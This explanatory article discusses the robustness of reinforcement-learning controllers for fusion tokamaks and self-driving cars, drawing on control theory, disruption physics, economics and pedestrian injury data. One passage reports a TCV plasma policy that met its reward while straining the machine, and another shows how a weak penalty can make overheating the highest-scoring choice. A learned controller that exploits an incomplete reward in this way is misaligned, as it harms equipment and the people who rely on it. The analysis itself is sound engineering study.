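# Why reinforcement learning controllers for fusion reactors and self-driving cars need high robustness

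## What is a learned controller, and when is it robust?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers have used it to train neural networks that control the plasma in experimental fusion reactors, and developers of self-driving cars are studying it for training driving software. A neural network that does such a job is called a learned controller. It is robust if it still performs well when conditions differ from those in its training. Whether it should be trusted with a power plant or a car in traffic depends largely on its robustness.

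### The feedback loop

A controller repeatedly measures the state of a system, compares the measurement with a target, and issues a command that should reduce the difference.

A tokamak, the most common type of experimental fusion reactor, is a ring-shaped vessel that confines plasma (a gas hot enough to conduct electricity) with magnetic fields. Operators stretch the plasma vertically so that it holds its heat better, but this also makes it unstable. Any drift up or down grows exponentially and can end in a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement that dumps the plasma's energy into the machine. On EXL-50U, a tokamak belonging to the Chinese company ENN, one coil pushes the plasma back. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which sensors measure the plasma's height, the controller turns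 the height error into a coil voltage between −180 and +180 volts, the coil's field moves the plasma, and the sensors measure again. In the paper's simulations, the loop runs 10,000 times a second.

A car following another car does much the same with its brakes. Radar measures the gap ahead, and the controller compares it with a target, such as 30 metres, and increases the brake pressure if the gap is too short. A fraction of a second later, the radar measures again. If worn brake pads slow the car less than they should, the gap keeps closing, so the next measurement shows a larger error and the controller brakes harder. Feedback therefore corrects for some problems that nobody planned for.

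Control engineers call the system that a controller acts on the "plant". For EXL-50U, the plant is the plasma with its coils and vessel. For self-driving, it is the vehicle, the road and the surrounding traffic.

### What reinforcement learning optimises

A controller's policy is the rule that turns measurements into commands. EXL-50U normally runs on a PID controller, a hand-tuned formula with terms for the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Xing and colleagues replaced this formula with a neural network that takes the plasma's height and returns a number between −1 and 1, which the software scales to a voltage.

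Training proceeds in episodes. An episode is one run of the plant from a starting state to a stopping condition, here 500 steps or the moment the plasma strays 5 centimetres from its target. After each step the policy earns a reward, a number that grades the result. With $Z_t$ as the height error at step $t$, the EXL-50U reward was

$$r_t = |Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|,$$

which is positive when the plasma has moved closer to the target. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, written $\theta$, to maximise the expected return:

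$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Training aims to maximize the total reward in an episode of $T$ steps, averaged over many episodes, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. The average covers everything random in an episode, such as sensor noise. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) describes reinforcement learning as optimal control with unknown dynamics. The objective is old, but the learner has to find out by trial and error how the plant responds.

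Without discounting, the EXL-50U rewards add up to the starting error minus the final error. This score doesn't measure how hard the coil works or how close the control loop is to instability, so two policies with equal scores can differ in both.

Most training happens in a simulator because learning takes many trials, and bad ones may damage or wear down real equipment, as Montana, Jacobs and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*. The EXL-50U policy trained for 100,000 simulated steps. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same routine for self-driving cars: building a simulator, training the policy in it and moving the policy to the vehicle.

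Engineers then usually freeze the policy. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) ran a network on the Swiss tokamak TCV without changing any of its weights after training. The network commanded 19 coils 10,000 times a second. A frozen policy still reacts to every measurement, but it does so by a fixed rule. If that rule is wrong for some condition, it will be equally wrong the next time that condition occurs.

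### Good scores, robustness, reliability and safety

Four properties of a controller are easy to confuse. Average performance is the mean score under conditions like those in training. Robustness is the ability to keep performance acceptable when the controlled system, the sensors or the surroundings differ from what the designers assumed. Reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety means not injuring people or damaging the machine or its surroundings. Fields use these terms differently, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats robustness and safety as parts of reliability.

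The controller that Montana and colleagues built has some of these properties but not others. It manages a simplified, simulated cooling loop of a submarine reactor that has lost its pumps, so the coolant circulates only because hot liquid rises and cold liquid sinks. The policy switches eight heaters, which stand in for reactor power. It earns one point per step for each heater that is on and receives a fixed penalty whenever the temperature reaches a limit. It performed well on average and kept the temperature below the limit from all the starting temperatures and tilt angles tried. To make it more robust, the researchers trained a version on temperature readings that were deliberately wrong by up to 1 kelvin. This version was robust to small sensor errors, but the temperature crossed the limit when they raised the error well beyond 1 kelvin. Even then, this version lost reward more slowly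 than one with ordinary training.

The policy's reliability is unknown, because simulated runs from chosen starting points don't establish its chance of getting through, for example, 1,000 hours at sea without crossing the limit. Safety depends partly on the size of the penalty, which reduces the reward for crossing the limit but doesn't prevent the policy from doing so. If the penalty were 2 points, a policy that overheated the loop with all eight heaters on would earn 6 points a step, more than a cautious policy with five heaters on.

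A controller can also be unsafe when nothing unexpected happens. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a policy from the TCV work that controlled the plasma successfully but strained the machine. The team then retrained the policy without access to the auxiliary coils. The rule against running a machine at its breaking point was easy to leave out of the reward because it is so obvious to plasma physicists. More robustness would not have helped, since the policy was doing what its training had rewarded. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient.

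### Robust to what?

A claim of robustness means little without a list of conditions. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) defines a system as robust only with respect to specified circumstances. The conditions in which a controller is meant to work are its operating domain. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. It can come from differences between the simulator and the real plant, ageing parts, new weather or unusual road users.

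Shift can also cause problems for hand-designed controllers. Xing and colleagues trained their policy on a reconstruction of one plasma discharge and tested it, still in simulation, on a reconstruction of another, with a target that rose 5 centimetres and then returned. They ran the same test on the PID formula and on a controller computed from a simplified model of the training discharge. The model-based controller never kept its error within 5 millimetres for the required 20 milliseconds. The learned policy met this requirement after 10 milliseconds and PID after 77. Over the whole run, however, the learned policy's time-weighted error was about twice that of PID. Adding a simple correction for accumulated error reduced the learned policy's time-weighted error to below PID's.

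A learned controller can work outside the range it was trained on, but someone still has to find out where it does. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy for a simulated plasma on the scale of ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France. When the heating and heat losses were altered, the policy still followed both of its targets at some operating points, including targets outside the training range.

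### Stability margins and Doyle's example

Classical control theory puts numbers on robustness. Take a plant whose error $x$ grows by 20 percent per step when left alone, and a controller that pushes back with 0.7 times the measured error:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t - 0.7\,g\,x_t.$$

Here $g$ is the plant's gain, its response per unit of command, which the designer believes to be 1. If the gain is 1, each step halves the error. The loop is stable as long as the factor $1.2 - 0.7g$ lies between −1 and 1, so the gain must be between about 0.29 and 3.14, a range called the gain margin. At lower gains the correction is too weak to stop the error from growing, and at higher gains it overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove.

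Delay has a margin as well. If the controller acts on a measurement one step old, the error swings back and forth but dies out. If the measurement is two steps old, an initial error of 1 millimetre becomes 1.9 millimetres on the opposite side by the eighth step, and the swings keep growing. Engineers often express this tolerance as a phase margin, which is the extra lag, in degrees of a 360-degree cycle, that would bring the loop to the edge of instability. Both kinds of stability margin measure how much the plant's response can change before control fails, which a score taken at the assumed gain and delay doesn't measure.

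In 1978 the control engineer John Doyle showed that a controller can be optimal for its model and have almost no margin. He studied the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, which combines a linear plant, bell-curve noise and a cost that adds up squared errors and squared commands. Its exact solution estimates the plant's hidden state from noisy measurements and acts on the estimate. When a controller can measure the full state directly, the corresponding theory guarantees generous margins. Doyle constructed a plant with two state variables for which no such guarantee survives the need to estimate. Its loop becomes unstable once the gain exceeds

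$$1 + \frac{1}{d f}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}, \qquad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q},$$

where $q$ is the weight that the cost places on errors and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise that drives the plant. Since $d$ and $f$ are each at least 4, the gain can never rise by more than a sixteenth. With $q$ and $\sigma$ both at 1,000, a rise of 0.1 percent is too much. Asking for tighter control, through a larger $q$, makes the loop more fragile.

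Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) used a simple learning algorithm to control a discretised version of Doyle's plant. The algorithm climbed towards higher reward from 30,000 random starting points, adjusting a policy with four numbers and no neural network. The best policy came within about 8 percent of the optimal cost, but it was stable only for plant gains between 0.9633 and 1.0109, so a rise of little more than 1 percent would destabilise it. More training would not have helped, because the optimal controller tolerates a rise of only 0.07 percent. They also considered an obvious remedy, stronger random disturbances during training, and found that it shrinks the margins further on this plant. Unlike a gain error, such disturbances act on the loop from outside without changing it.

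It is less clear how often this matters in practice. In Doyle's plant, the same noise affects both state variables equally, and an engineer can recover good margins under a more ordinary noise model. But real cases do occur. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compared LQG controllers with a hand-tuned one for a mirror-alignment loop, and every LQG design that beat the hand-tuned controller on both performance measures had a poor phase margin.

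Fragile plants also take more data to learn to control. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on how far a controller computed from recorded data must fall short of the optimum. This minimum shortfall grows with the sensitivity of the control cost to errors in the model and shrinks as the data carry more information about the plant. The sensitivity is high for plants like Doyle's, so any algorithm needs far more data to learn to control them well. The proof covers linear plants and fixed linear controllers, which are easier problems than plasmas and traffic.

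### The argument for high robustness

Researchers often assert that fusion and driving need more than a good average score. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) names both as fields where designers must consider worst cases. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, write that agents in high-risk settings must be highly robust to unfamiliar scenarios, and Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019), in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, ask for the kind of guarantees that control theory traditionally gives. These remarks serve as motivation for technical work, and their authors do not argue them at length. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

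1. Failures are costly. Losing control of a plasma can damage the reactor, and losing control of a car can kill.
2. Conditions vary. No two plasmas or journeys are the same, and equipment ages.
3. Some conditions are unforeseen, so no training programme includes them all.
4. There is little time to correct an error before it does harm.

The controller must perform acceptably across a wide range of conditions, including some it did not encounter in training.

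The case for high robustness depends on each premise. If failures did little damage, operators could let the controller fail and retrain it. If conditions hardly varied, the average score in training would predict performance in use fairly well. If designers could foresee every condition, they could train the controller for each one, and if errors developed slowly, a person or a simpler controller could step in.

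The conclusion also assumes that the learned controller itself must be robust. *Robustness by Design*, by Glukhov, Subbotin and Nurgaliev, proposes getting part of the robustness from explicit contracts between the modules of a fusion control system. These contracts define where each module applies and what takes over outside that domain. A learned controller with a narrow operating domain could then be acceptable, provided that something detects the edge of the domain in time and the fallback works from there.

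## How much control error can a tokamak tolerate?

If a controller loses control of a tokamak plasma, the machine can be damaged within milliseconds. How large an error causes such a loss depends on how fast errors grow and how strongly the coils can correct them. How many losses are acceptable depends mostly on the repairs and lost output that each one causes.

### How a tokamak confines plasma

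Fusion requires temperatures above 100 million degrees Celsius, and a plasma that hot must not touch a solid wall. Magnetic fields keep it away because charged particles spiral along field lines and cross them only slowly. Coils around the tokamak's ring-shaped chamber produce a strong field that runs the long way around the ring. With that field alone, particles would drift to the wall, so the machine also drives a current of up to several million amperes through the plasma, usually with a transformer coil in the hole of the ring. This current produces a second field, which twists the field lines into helices that lie on nested closed surfaces. Particles that follow these lines stay clear of the wall.

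Other coils control the plasma's position and shape, including its vertical stretch, or elongation. Greater elongation improves confinement but makes the plasma less stable. Nelson, Garnier and colleagues (2024) modelled this trade-off in *Implications of Vertical Stability Control on the SPARC Tokamak*. SPARC is a compact tokamak that the US company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building. A plasma's confinement time, which is how long it holds its heat, grows roughly as its elongation to the power 0.7. SPARC's planned elongation of 1.75 therefore gives about 48 percent more confinement time than a circular cross-section, other things being equal.

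### Why a tall plasma is unstable

The coils that stretch the plasma sit above and below it and carry current in the same direction as the plasma does. Parallel currents attract, so both coils pull on the plasma. Their pulls cancel halfway between them. If the plasma moves up by a millimetre, the upper coil pulls harder and the lower one more weakly, so the plasma keeps moving up.

With no metal nearby, it would reach the wall in microseconds. The metal vessel slows it down, because a moving plasma induces currents in the vessel that push back. These currents fade as electrical resistance turns them into heat, in about 45 milliseconds in SPARC, and the plasma creeps on as they fade. The result is a vertical error $z$ that grows exponentially from its starting value $z_0$:

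$$z(t) = z_0\, e^{\gamma t}.$$

Without effective control, an error in the plasma's position grows exponentially at a rate $\gamma$. At an illustrative rate of 500 per second, an error of 1 centimetre becomes 1.6 centimetres after 1 millisecond and 7.4 centimetres after 4. A control loop that runs 10,000 times a second, as on TCV, issues 40 commands in those 4 milliseconds. If a policy responds to an unfamiliar situation with 40 ineffective commands in a row, the plasma may be beyond recovery, and commands that push it the wrong way would lose it sooner.

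SPARC should tolerate larger control errors. Its thick wall, which has to withstand the forces of disruptions, also slows the vertical drift. Nelson and colleagues calculated a growth rate of 91 per second for the planned operating point. At that rate, an error of 1 centimetre grows to only 1.4 centimetres in 4 milliseconds. Some plasma shapes that SPARC may pass through while shutting down have growth rates above 100 per second, so the controller may have to handle faster drift at the end of a pulse than during the main part.

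### How far a plasma can move and still come back

Engineers measure this tolerance as the maximum controllable displacement, the largest sudden vertical shift from which the control system can bring the plasma back. They express it as a fraction of the minor radius, which is half the width of the plasma's cross-section and 57 centimetres in SPARC. Nelson and colleagues used thresholds from an earlier comparison of several tokamaks: a machine that can recover from a shift of only 2 percent is certain to lose control, about 4 percent is marginal, more than 5 percent is "safe" and more than 10 percent is "robust".

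SPARC should tolerate a plasma displacement of 6 to 7 percent of its minor radius, or about 3.5 to 4 centimetres. Nelson and colleagues expect most disturbances to stay within 3 percent, but several at once could total 5 percent. Some would be real movements, such as those caused by bursts of particles from the plasma's edge. These bursts have shifted the plasma by up to 5 to 10 percent of the minor radius on the European tokamak JET, and by about 3 percent on DIII-D in the United States. Other disturbances would come from sensor noise, because the controller moves the plasma when it responds to a false reading.

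At SPARC's growth rate, an uncorrected error grows from 5 to 6 percent in only 2 milliseconds. At a growth rate of 500 per second, that would take less than 0.4 milliseconds, and the recoverable displacement would also be smaller.

Much of a tokamak's tolerance for control error depends on its hardware. In one set of simulations, Nelson and colleagues shifted a family of SPARC plasmas by 5 percent and counted a plasma as recovered if it returned to the centre without coming within 1 centimetre of the wall. The controller was a simple formula that responded to the plasma's position and velocity. It recovered every plasma when the coils could carry 20,000 amperes, but with a limit of 15,000 it lost several of those with the fastest-growing instabilities. Longer sensor delays required more voltage. With 0.2 milliseconds of sensor filtering, 300 volts was enough to recover every plasma, but with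 1 millisecond it took about 450.

The same work gives an example of a tokamak that differs from its model. A detailed three-dimensional simulation showed that currents in the metal supports of the control coils would nearly halve the coils' effect on the plasma during the first 5 milliseconds, so the designers added insulation to interrupt those currents. If they had missed the problem, a controller tuned on a model without the supports would have had about half the expected effect on the plasma during that time.

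### Limits that apply to every controller

Better software can't remove all of these constraints. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), a published version of Gunter Stein's 1989 lecture, lists three facts about unstable systems. They are measurably harder to control than stable ones, they depend on their controllers at every moment, and feedback can stabilise them only within a limited region.

The first follows from a result that Hendrik Bode derived for feedback loops. Let $S(\omega)$ be the loop's sensitivity, the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency $\omega$. Below 1, feedback suppresses the disturbance, and above 1 it makes things worse. For a plant with one unstable mode that grows at rate $p$, every stabilising linear controller satisfies

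$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi p.$$

A controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies also amplifies them at others. Stein compared this to digging a ditch, which moves dirt but doesn't get rid of any. The faster the instability, the greater the net amplification.

In principle, the designer could spread the amplification so thinly over high frequencies that it did no harm. In practice, sensors, computers, power supplies and the plant itself behave predictably only up to some frequency, which Stein called the available bandwidth, $\Omega_a$. All the amplification has to fit below it, so the largest value of $S$ is at least

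$$S_{\min} = e^{\pi p/\Omega_a}.$$

This is why a person can balance a broomstick on one hand but not a pencil, which falls too fast for them to correct.

Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with an unstable mode that grew at a rate of 6 per second and an available bandwidth of about 40 radians per second. Given the performance its designers wanted, no controller could hold the sensitivity below about 1.75. This corresponds to a phase margin of roughly 35 degrees, but the military specification required 45. Several teams used modern optimisation tools to look for an acceptable controller before accepting that none existed, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the rate of the instability.

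The rule gives a rough estimate for tokamaks. Nelson and colleagues assumed filtering and delays totaling about 0.5 milliseconds, which limits the available bandwidth to roughly 2,000 radians per second. SPARC's growth rate of 91 per second is about 22 times smaller, so the unavoidable amplification of disturbances is only about 15 percent. With the same delay and a growth rate of 500 per second, the bandwidth would be only 4 times the growth rate, and feedback would more than double the effect of some disturbances. A neural network controller isn't linear, but a smooth one behaves much like a linear controller for small errors around a fixed target, so training can't remove the limit for those errors.

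Because actuators are limited, a controller can stabilize the plasma only near its target position. Suppose the vertical error obeys $\dot z = \gamma z - b u$, where $u$ is the command, $b$ its effect on the plasma and $u_{\max}$ the largest command the hardware allows. Once $z$ exceeds $b\,u_{\max}/\gamma$, the error grows even at full power, so no controller can bring the plasma back, however well it performs inside that boundary. Limits on how fast an actuator can move have the same effect. Stein cited press reports that such limits caused the 1989 crash of a Swedish Gripen fighter prototype. In his simulations of the X-29, the aircraft followed one command but diverged when given a slightly larger one. Tests with small disturbances are therefore weak evidence of how a learned plasma controller behaves near the boundary.

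### What happens in a disruption

If the plasma escapes control or becomes unstable for another reason, it usually disrupts. *Disruption Modelling for Engineering and Physics Design of Tokamak Energy's ST-E1* (Scarpari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides disruption into two phases.

The thermal quench comes first. The nested magnetic surfaces break up, and the plasma's heat escapes along the field lines to the wall. In SPARC the fastest part may take between 50 microseconds and 1 millisecond, which is much too short for any controller to intervene. Impurities from the wall often enter the plasma and cool it further.

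Cold plasma conducts electricity poorly, so the current then dies away. This is called the current quench, and on JET it takes 5 to 50 milliseconds. An empirical lower limit on its duration, 1.67 milliseconds per square metre of plasma cross-section, gives a minimum of about 3 milliseconds for SPARC and 36 for ITER. The collapsing current induces other currents in the surrounding metal, and the magnetic field exerts forces on them. On JET's vessel these forces can reach several meganewtons, the weight of several hundred tonnes.

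SPARC's plasma current would store roughly 100 megajoules of magnetic energy, about as much energy as 25 kilograms of TNT releases. This figure is half the product of the current, 8.7 million amperes, and the magnetic flux it would produce, which *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (Boozer, 2025) estimates. The energy grows with the size of the machine and the square of the current, so ITER, which is more than three times as large and designed for 15 million amperes, would store about ten times as much. The plasma also holds thermal energy, which these figures don't include.

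Some disruptions begin with a loss of vertical control. The plasma drifts up or down into the wall, perhaps while still hot, and part of its current flows through the vessel. Engineers call this a vertical displacement event. According to Scarpari and colleagues, it is generally the more dangerous kind of disruption because its forces are lopsided and concentrated near the point of contact. It is also the kind that an error in vertical control causes most directly.

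The current quench can also produce runaway electrons. As the current falls, it induces a voltage around the ring. Collisions slow most electrons, but the drag weakens as an electron speeds up, so a few accelerate to nearly the speed of light. They knock other electrons to high speed, and the resulting avalanche grows exponentially with the plasma current. *Runaway electron generation in disruptions mitigated by deuterium and noble gas injection* (Ekmark, Hoppe and colleagues, 2025) calls avoiding this a critical challenge for future high-current tokamaks. In a power plant, gamma rays from the radioactive walls may also knock electrons to high speed. *Runaway electron-induced plasma facing component damage in tokamaks* (2025) lists this as a possible new problem for ARC, the power plant that Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to operate in the early 2030s.

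Operators can soften, or mitigate, a disruption by injecting gas or frozen pellets in time. The injected material makes the plasma radiate its energy over the whole wall and usually slows the decay of the current. Injection helps less against runaway electrons. *ARC Disruption Physics and Strategy*, a conference talk by Sweeney, Riccardo and colleagues, reported simulations of the ARC tokamak in which gas injection alone might not prevent a runaway beam, and such a beam melted the wall to a depth of millimetres.

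### How often plasmas disrupt, and how rarely they may

About 3 to 4 percent of routine plasma pulses on JET ended in a disruption, according to a survey cited in Gupta's *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026). The rate was higher under demanding conditions, and JET's later high-current campaigns with a metal wall had far more disruptions than a reactor could tolerate.

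Boozer argues that disruptions are so common because the plasma is stable only if its current is suitably distributed between the centre and the edge. He calculated that the whole range of stable current profiles spans a change of only about 16 percent in the current's magnetic flux. A plasma can therefore drift from the most stable profile to an unstable one about six times as fast as the flux could run down. In a power plant this drift takes minutes, so the controller has far more time than it has to correct a vertical error, but its tools are weaker. In one version of ARC, driving the whole plasma current from outside would take at least 81 megawatts, more than half of the 156 megawatts with which the fusion reactions heat the plasma. A controller can thus fail by reacting to a vertical error a few milliseconds late, or by missing a slow drift in the current profile until it has too little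 power to reverse the drift.

ITER will have to do much better than JET. *Progress in disruption prevention for ITER* (Strait, Barr and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan to start the machine at low current, where disruptions do little harm, and improve how it handles them as the current rises. By the time ITER reaches full fusion power, only 1 percent of pulses may disrupt, and operators must mitigate 95 to 99 percent of those disruptions. Unmitigated ones may occur in only about 1 pulse in 10,000. If 1 percent of pulses disrupt, meeting that limit requires 99 percent mitigation, because 95 percent would leave an unmitigated disruption in 1 pulse in 2,000. Above 8.4 million amperes, some unmitigated disruptions may be so severe that the machine could tolerate only one or two in its lifetime.

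Published targets for power plants differ enormously. In *ARC disruption physics and strategy*, Sweeney, Riccardo and colleagues (2026) aim for operation without disruptions but want ARC to withstand one mitigated disruption a day. If its pulses last 15 minutes, as in an earlier design, that is about 1 pulse in 96, close to ITER's 1 percent. Boozer repeats, without a source, a common view that more than one mild disruption a month makes fusion power uneconomic. Takeda, in *The Economic Performance of Fusion Power Plant on Future Deregulated Electricity Market*, arrived at 0.3 unplanned outages a year, including disruptions. In a workshop talk, Eidietis (2021) ruled out both disruptions and early controlled shutdowns for a commercial reactor, unless it stores enough heat to last through a restart.

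ARC's target allows more than a thousand times as many events as Takeda's, mainly because the events are different. After a mitigated disruption, ARC should restart within tens of seconds, without interrupting its electricity supply. Takeda counted outages, in which the plant stops delivering power.

Sweeney and colleagues say only that unmitigated disruptions must be rare in ARC, and expect experience with SPARC to show how rare. Even at one disruption a day, mitigation that worked 99 percent of the time would leave an unmitigated disruption about every 100 days. To reduce that to one a decade, mitigation would have to work about 99.97 percent of the time. If the plasma controller prevented more disruptions, mitigation could meet the same limit with a lower success rate.

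Equipment faults alone could exceed the strictest limits, even if the policy made no mistakes. According to Stein, even the best electronic equipment fails once every 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours. At that rate, a single control channel running all year would fail about 0.9 to 9 times. If each failure stopped the plant, even the lower figure would be three times Takeda's limit.

### What a disruption costs a power plant

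The ARC and Takeda targets can be compared by estimating how much money disruptions cost. In *The Impact of Disruptions on the Economics of a Tokamak Power Plant*, Maris, Wang and colleagues (2024) model how disruptions add expense and reduce revenue. They calculate the effect on the levelised cost of electricity, which is the average price at which a plant has to sell its power to cover its costs. They sort disruptions by how long the plant takes to return to operation, identify the repair steps that set this time, and work out how well a plant must handle disruptions to reach a given levelised cost. According to Gupta's summary of the result, even moderate disruption rates could threaten the commercial viability of fusion.

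A much simpler formula shows why repair time matters so much. Suppose a plant has fixed yearly costs $C$ and power output $P$, and would otherwise run for all $T$ hours of the year. If disruptions of type $i$ happen $n_i$ times a year, each costing $c_i$ in repairs and $\tau_i$ hours of output, then

$$\text{cost per unit of electricity} = \frac{C + \sum_i n_i c_i}{P\left(T - \sum_i n_i \tau_i\right)}.$$

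Leaving out the repair bills, this gives the following illustrative figures:

| Disruptions | Time out of service after each | Output lost | Rise in cost of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 20 seconds | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| One a month | 1 day | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| One a year | 30 days | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| One in ten years | 1 year | 10% | 11.1% |

One severe disruption in ten years can do more economic harm than 3,650 mild ones, so a limit on the number of disruptions means little without a limit on the damage each one does. Including repair costs would make the difference larger, since a mild disruption followed by a quick restart requires no new parts. However, the formula understates the harm from frequent disruptions because it ignores the wear they cause and the chance that one of them escapes mitigation. It also ignores the type of market the plant sells into. Takeda found that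 a plant in a deregulated market is more sensitive to the frequency of unplanned outages than one in a conventional market.

Stopping a plasma early to avoid a disruption also costs money. *A cost-based criterion for implementing data-driven disruption prediction* (2023) compares the cost of disruptions with that of unnecessary shutdowns. It finds that, under realistic assumptions about both, existing prediction methods are already good enough to reduce operating costs. However, a plant that saves money by using a predictor may still have too many disruptions to be competitive. A controller that shuts the plasma down whenever a measurement looks unfamiliar may protect the machine but still be too expensive.

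### Is the plasma controller safety-critical?

As Gupta notes, a fusion reaction doesn't run away when the controller fails, because the plasma cools and the reaction stops. The plasma contains little fuel at any moment and burns only while it stays hot and confined. A fission reactor contains fuel for months or years of operation, and its chain reaction can accelerate under some conditions. Stein treated "unstable" as another word for "dangerous" and gave the Chernobyl reactor and the Gripen as examples, but the Chernobyl comparison doesn't apply to fusion.

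Whether the controller is safety-critical then depends on whose safety is meant. The term clearly applies if it covers damage to equipment, because control errors can melt the wall, strain the vessel and shut the plant for repairs. These losses fall mainly on the owner. The disruption-rate figures above are limits on this kind of harm.

Harm to people would come from other hazards. Tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen used as fuel, can spread through air and water. Neutrons from the fusion reactions make the wall radioactive, and the plasma erodes some of it into dust. The superconducting magnets store enough energy to burn through equipment if a coil fails and the energy has no safe path out.

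Of these hazards, the plasma controller mainly affects those inside the vessel. It has no influence on tritium in the fuel-processing plant, and it doesn't vary the steady current in the large coils around the ring, although a disruption can disturb the magnets. Inside the vessel, a severe disruption can stir up radioactive dust, release tritium trapped in the wall, or damage a cooling pipe. It also puts mechanical stress on the vessel, which is the first barrier that keeps tritium and dust in. The public would receive a radiation dose only if that barrier and the ones behind it failed or leaked. Workers face a more direct risk because each damaged component means more maintenance on a radioactive machine, even if robots do most of it.

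How reliable the controller must be therefore depends on the design of the rest of the plant. If the vessel and building can contain tritium and dust after the worst unmitigated disruption, public safety doesn't depend on the controller, and its failures are mainly an economic problem. If the designers rely on the controller to prevent disruptions that the vessel could not survive, the controller is safety-critical, and its failure rate must meet a safety target as well as an economic one.

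## How much error can a car driving near people tolerate?

At 30 miles an hour, a car that brakes half a second late can hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have missed, and the pedestrian then has about a one-in-four chance of serious injury. Human drivers rarely make fatal errors. Americans drive 90 to 100 million miles for each road death, and a learned controller that replaces human drivers has to do at least as well in situations its designers could not list in advance.

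### Half a second at 30 miles an hour

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking. At speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and deceleration $a$, it is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car travelling at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres per second). The car takes 0.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. It travels 6.7 metres before the brakes act and 12.8 metres while braking, so the pedestrian must be at least about 19.5 metres away for the car to stop in time.

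If the software takes 1 second to react, perhaps because it first classifies the pedestrian as a shadow, the car has only 6.1 metres left for braking and hits the pedestrian at about 22 miles an hour. In general, a car that reacts later than it needed to by $\Delta t$ hits at a speed of

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2\,a\,v\,\Delta t},$$

provided that it starts braking before it reaches the person. Because of the square root, the first tenths of a second matter most. A delay of only 0.1 seconds already causes an impact at about 10 miles an hour.

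Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, estimated how dangerous such impacts are. They analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck someone aged 16 or over, and gave the severe cases less weight because crash databases contain too many of them. For the pedestrian in the example, their formulas give these risks, assuming a person of average age and a vehicle of average height:

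| Reaction time | Impact speed | Risk of serious or fatal injury | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | no impact | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 s | 10 mph | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 s | 15 mph | 11% | 0.4% |
| 1.0 s | 22 mph | 24% | 1.5% |
| 1.5 s | 30 mph | 51% | 7% |

The risk of death reaches 50 percent at 42 miles an hour, and it is higher for older people. A 75-year-old hit at 22 miles an hour has about a 4 percent chance of dying and a 44 percent chance of at least serious injury. The risk of serious injury also depends on the vehicle. At an impact speed of 27 miles an hour, it was 29 percent with a bonnet as high as a typical car's and 60 percent with one as high as a typical pickup's. The study left out children, so these figures don't cover them.

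Like a tokamak's coils, brakes have a maximum force. Once the pedestrian is less than 12.8 metres ahead, no controller can stop the car in time. Much of safe driving therefore consists of avoiding such situations. A driver who sees parked cars near a school and slows to 20 miles an hour can take a second to react and still stop in under 15 metres.

A change in how well the car brakes can do as much harm as a slow reaction. If a wet road reduces braking from 7 to 4 metres per second squared, the car in the example hits the pedestrian at about 20 miles an hour even though it reacts in 0.5 seconds. A policy that learned its approach speeds on dry roads could approach too fast every time it rains.

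### How rarely human drivers fail

An estimated 16,750 people died on US roads in the first half of 2026, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The rate was 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one every 98 million miles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths and a rate of 1.10 for all of 2025. About 2.4 million people were injured in 2023, or roughly 75 for every 100 million miles.

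Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 8,000 years to cover 98 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 3.3 million hours of driving. The better end of Stein's range for electronic equipment is one failure every 10,000 hours. A driverless car with a single control channel that failed at that rate would be more dangerous than human drivers if more than about one in 330 of those failures killed someone. That limit leaves no allowance for mistakes by the policy.

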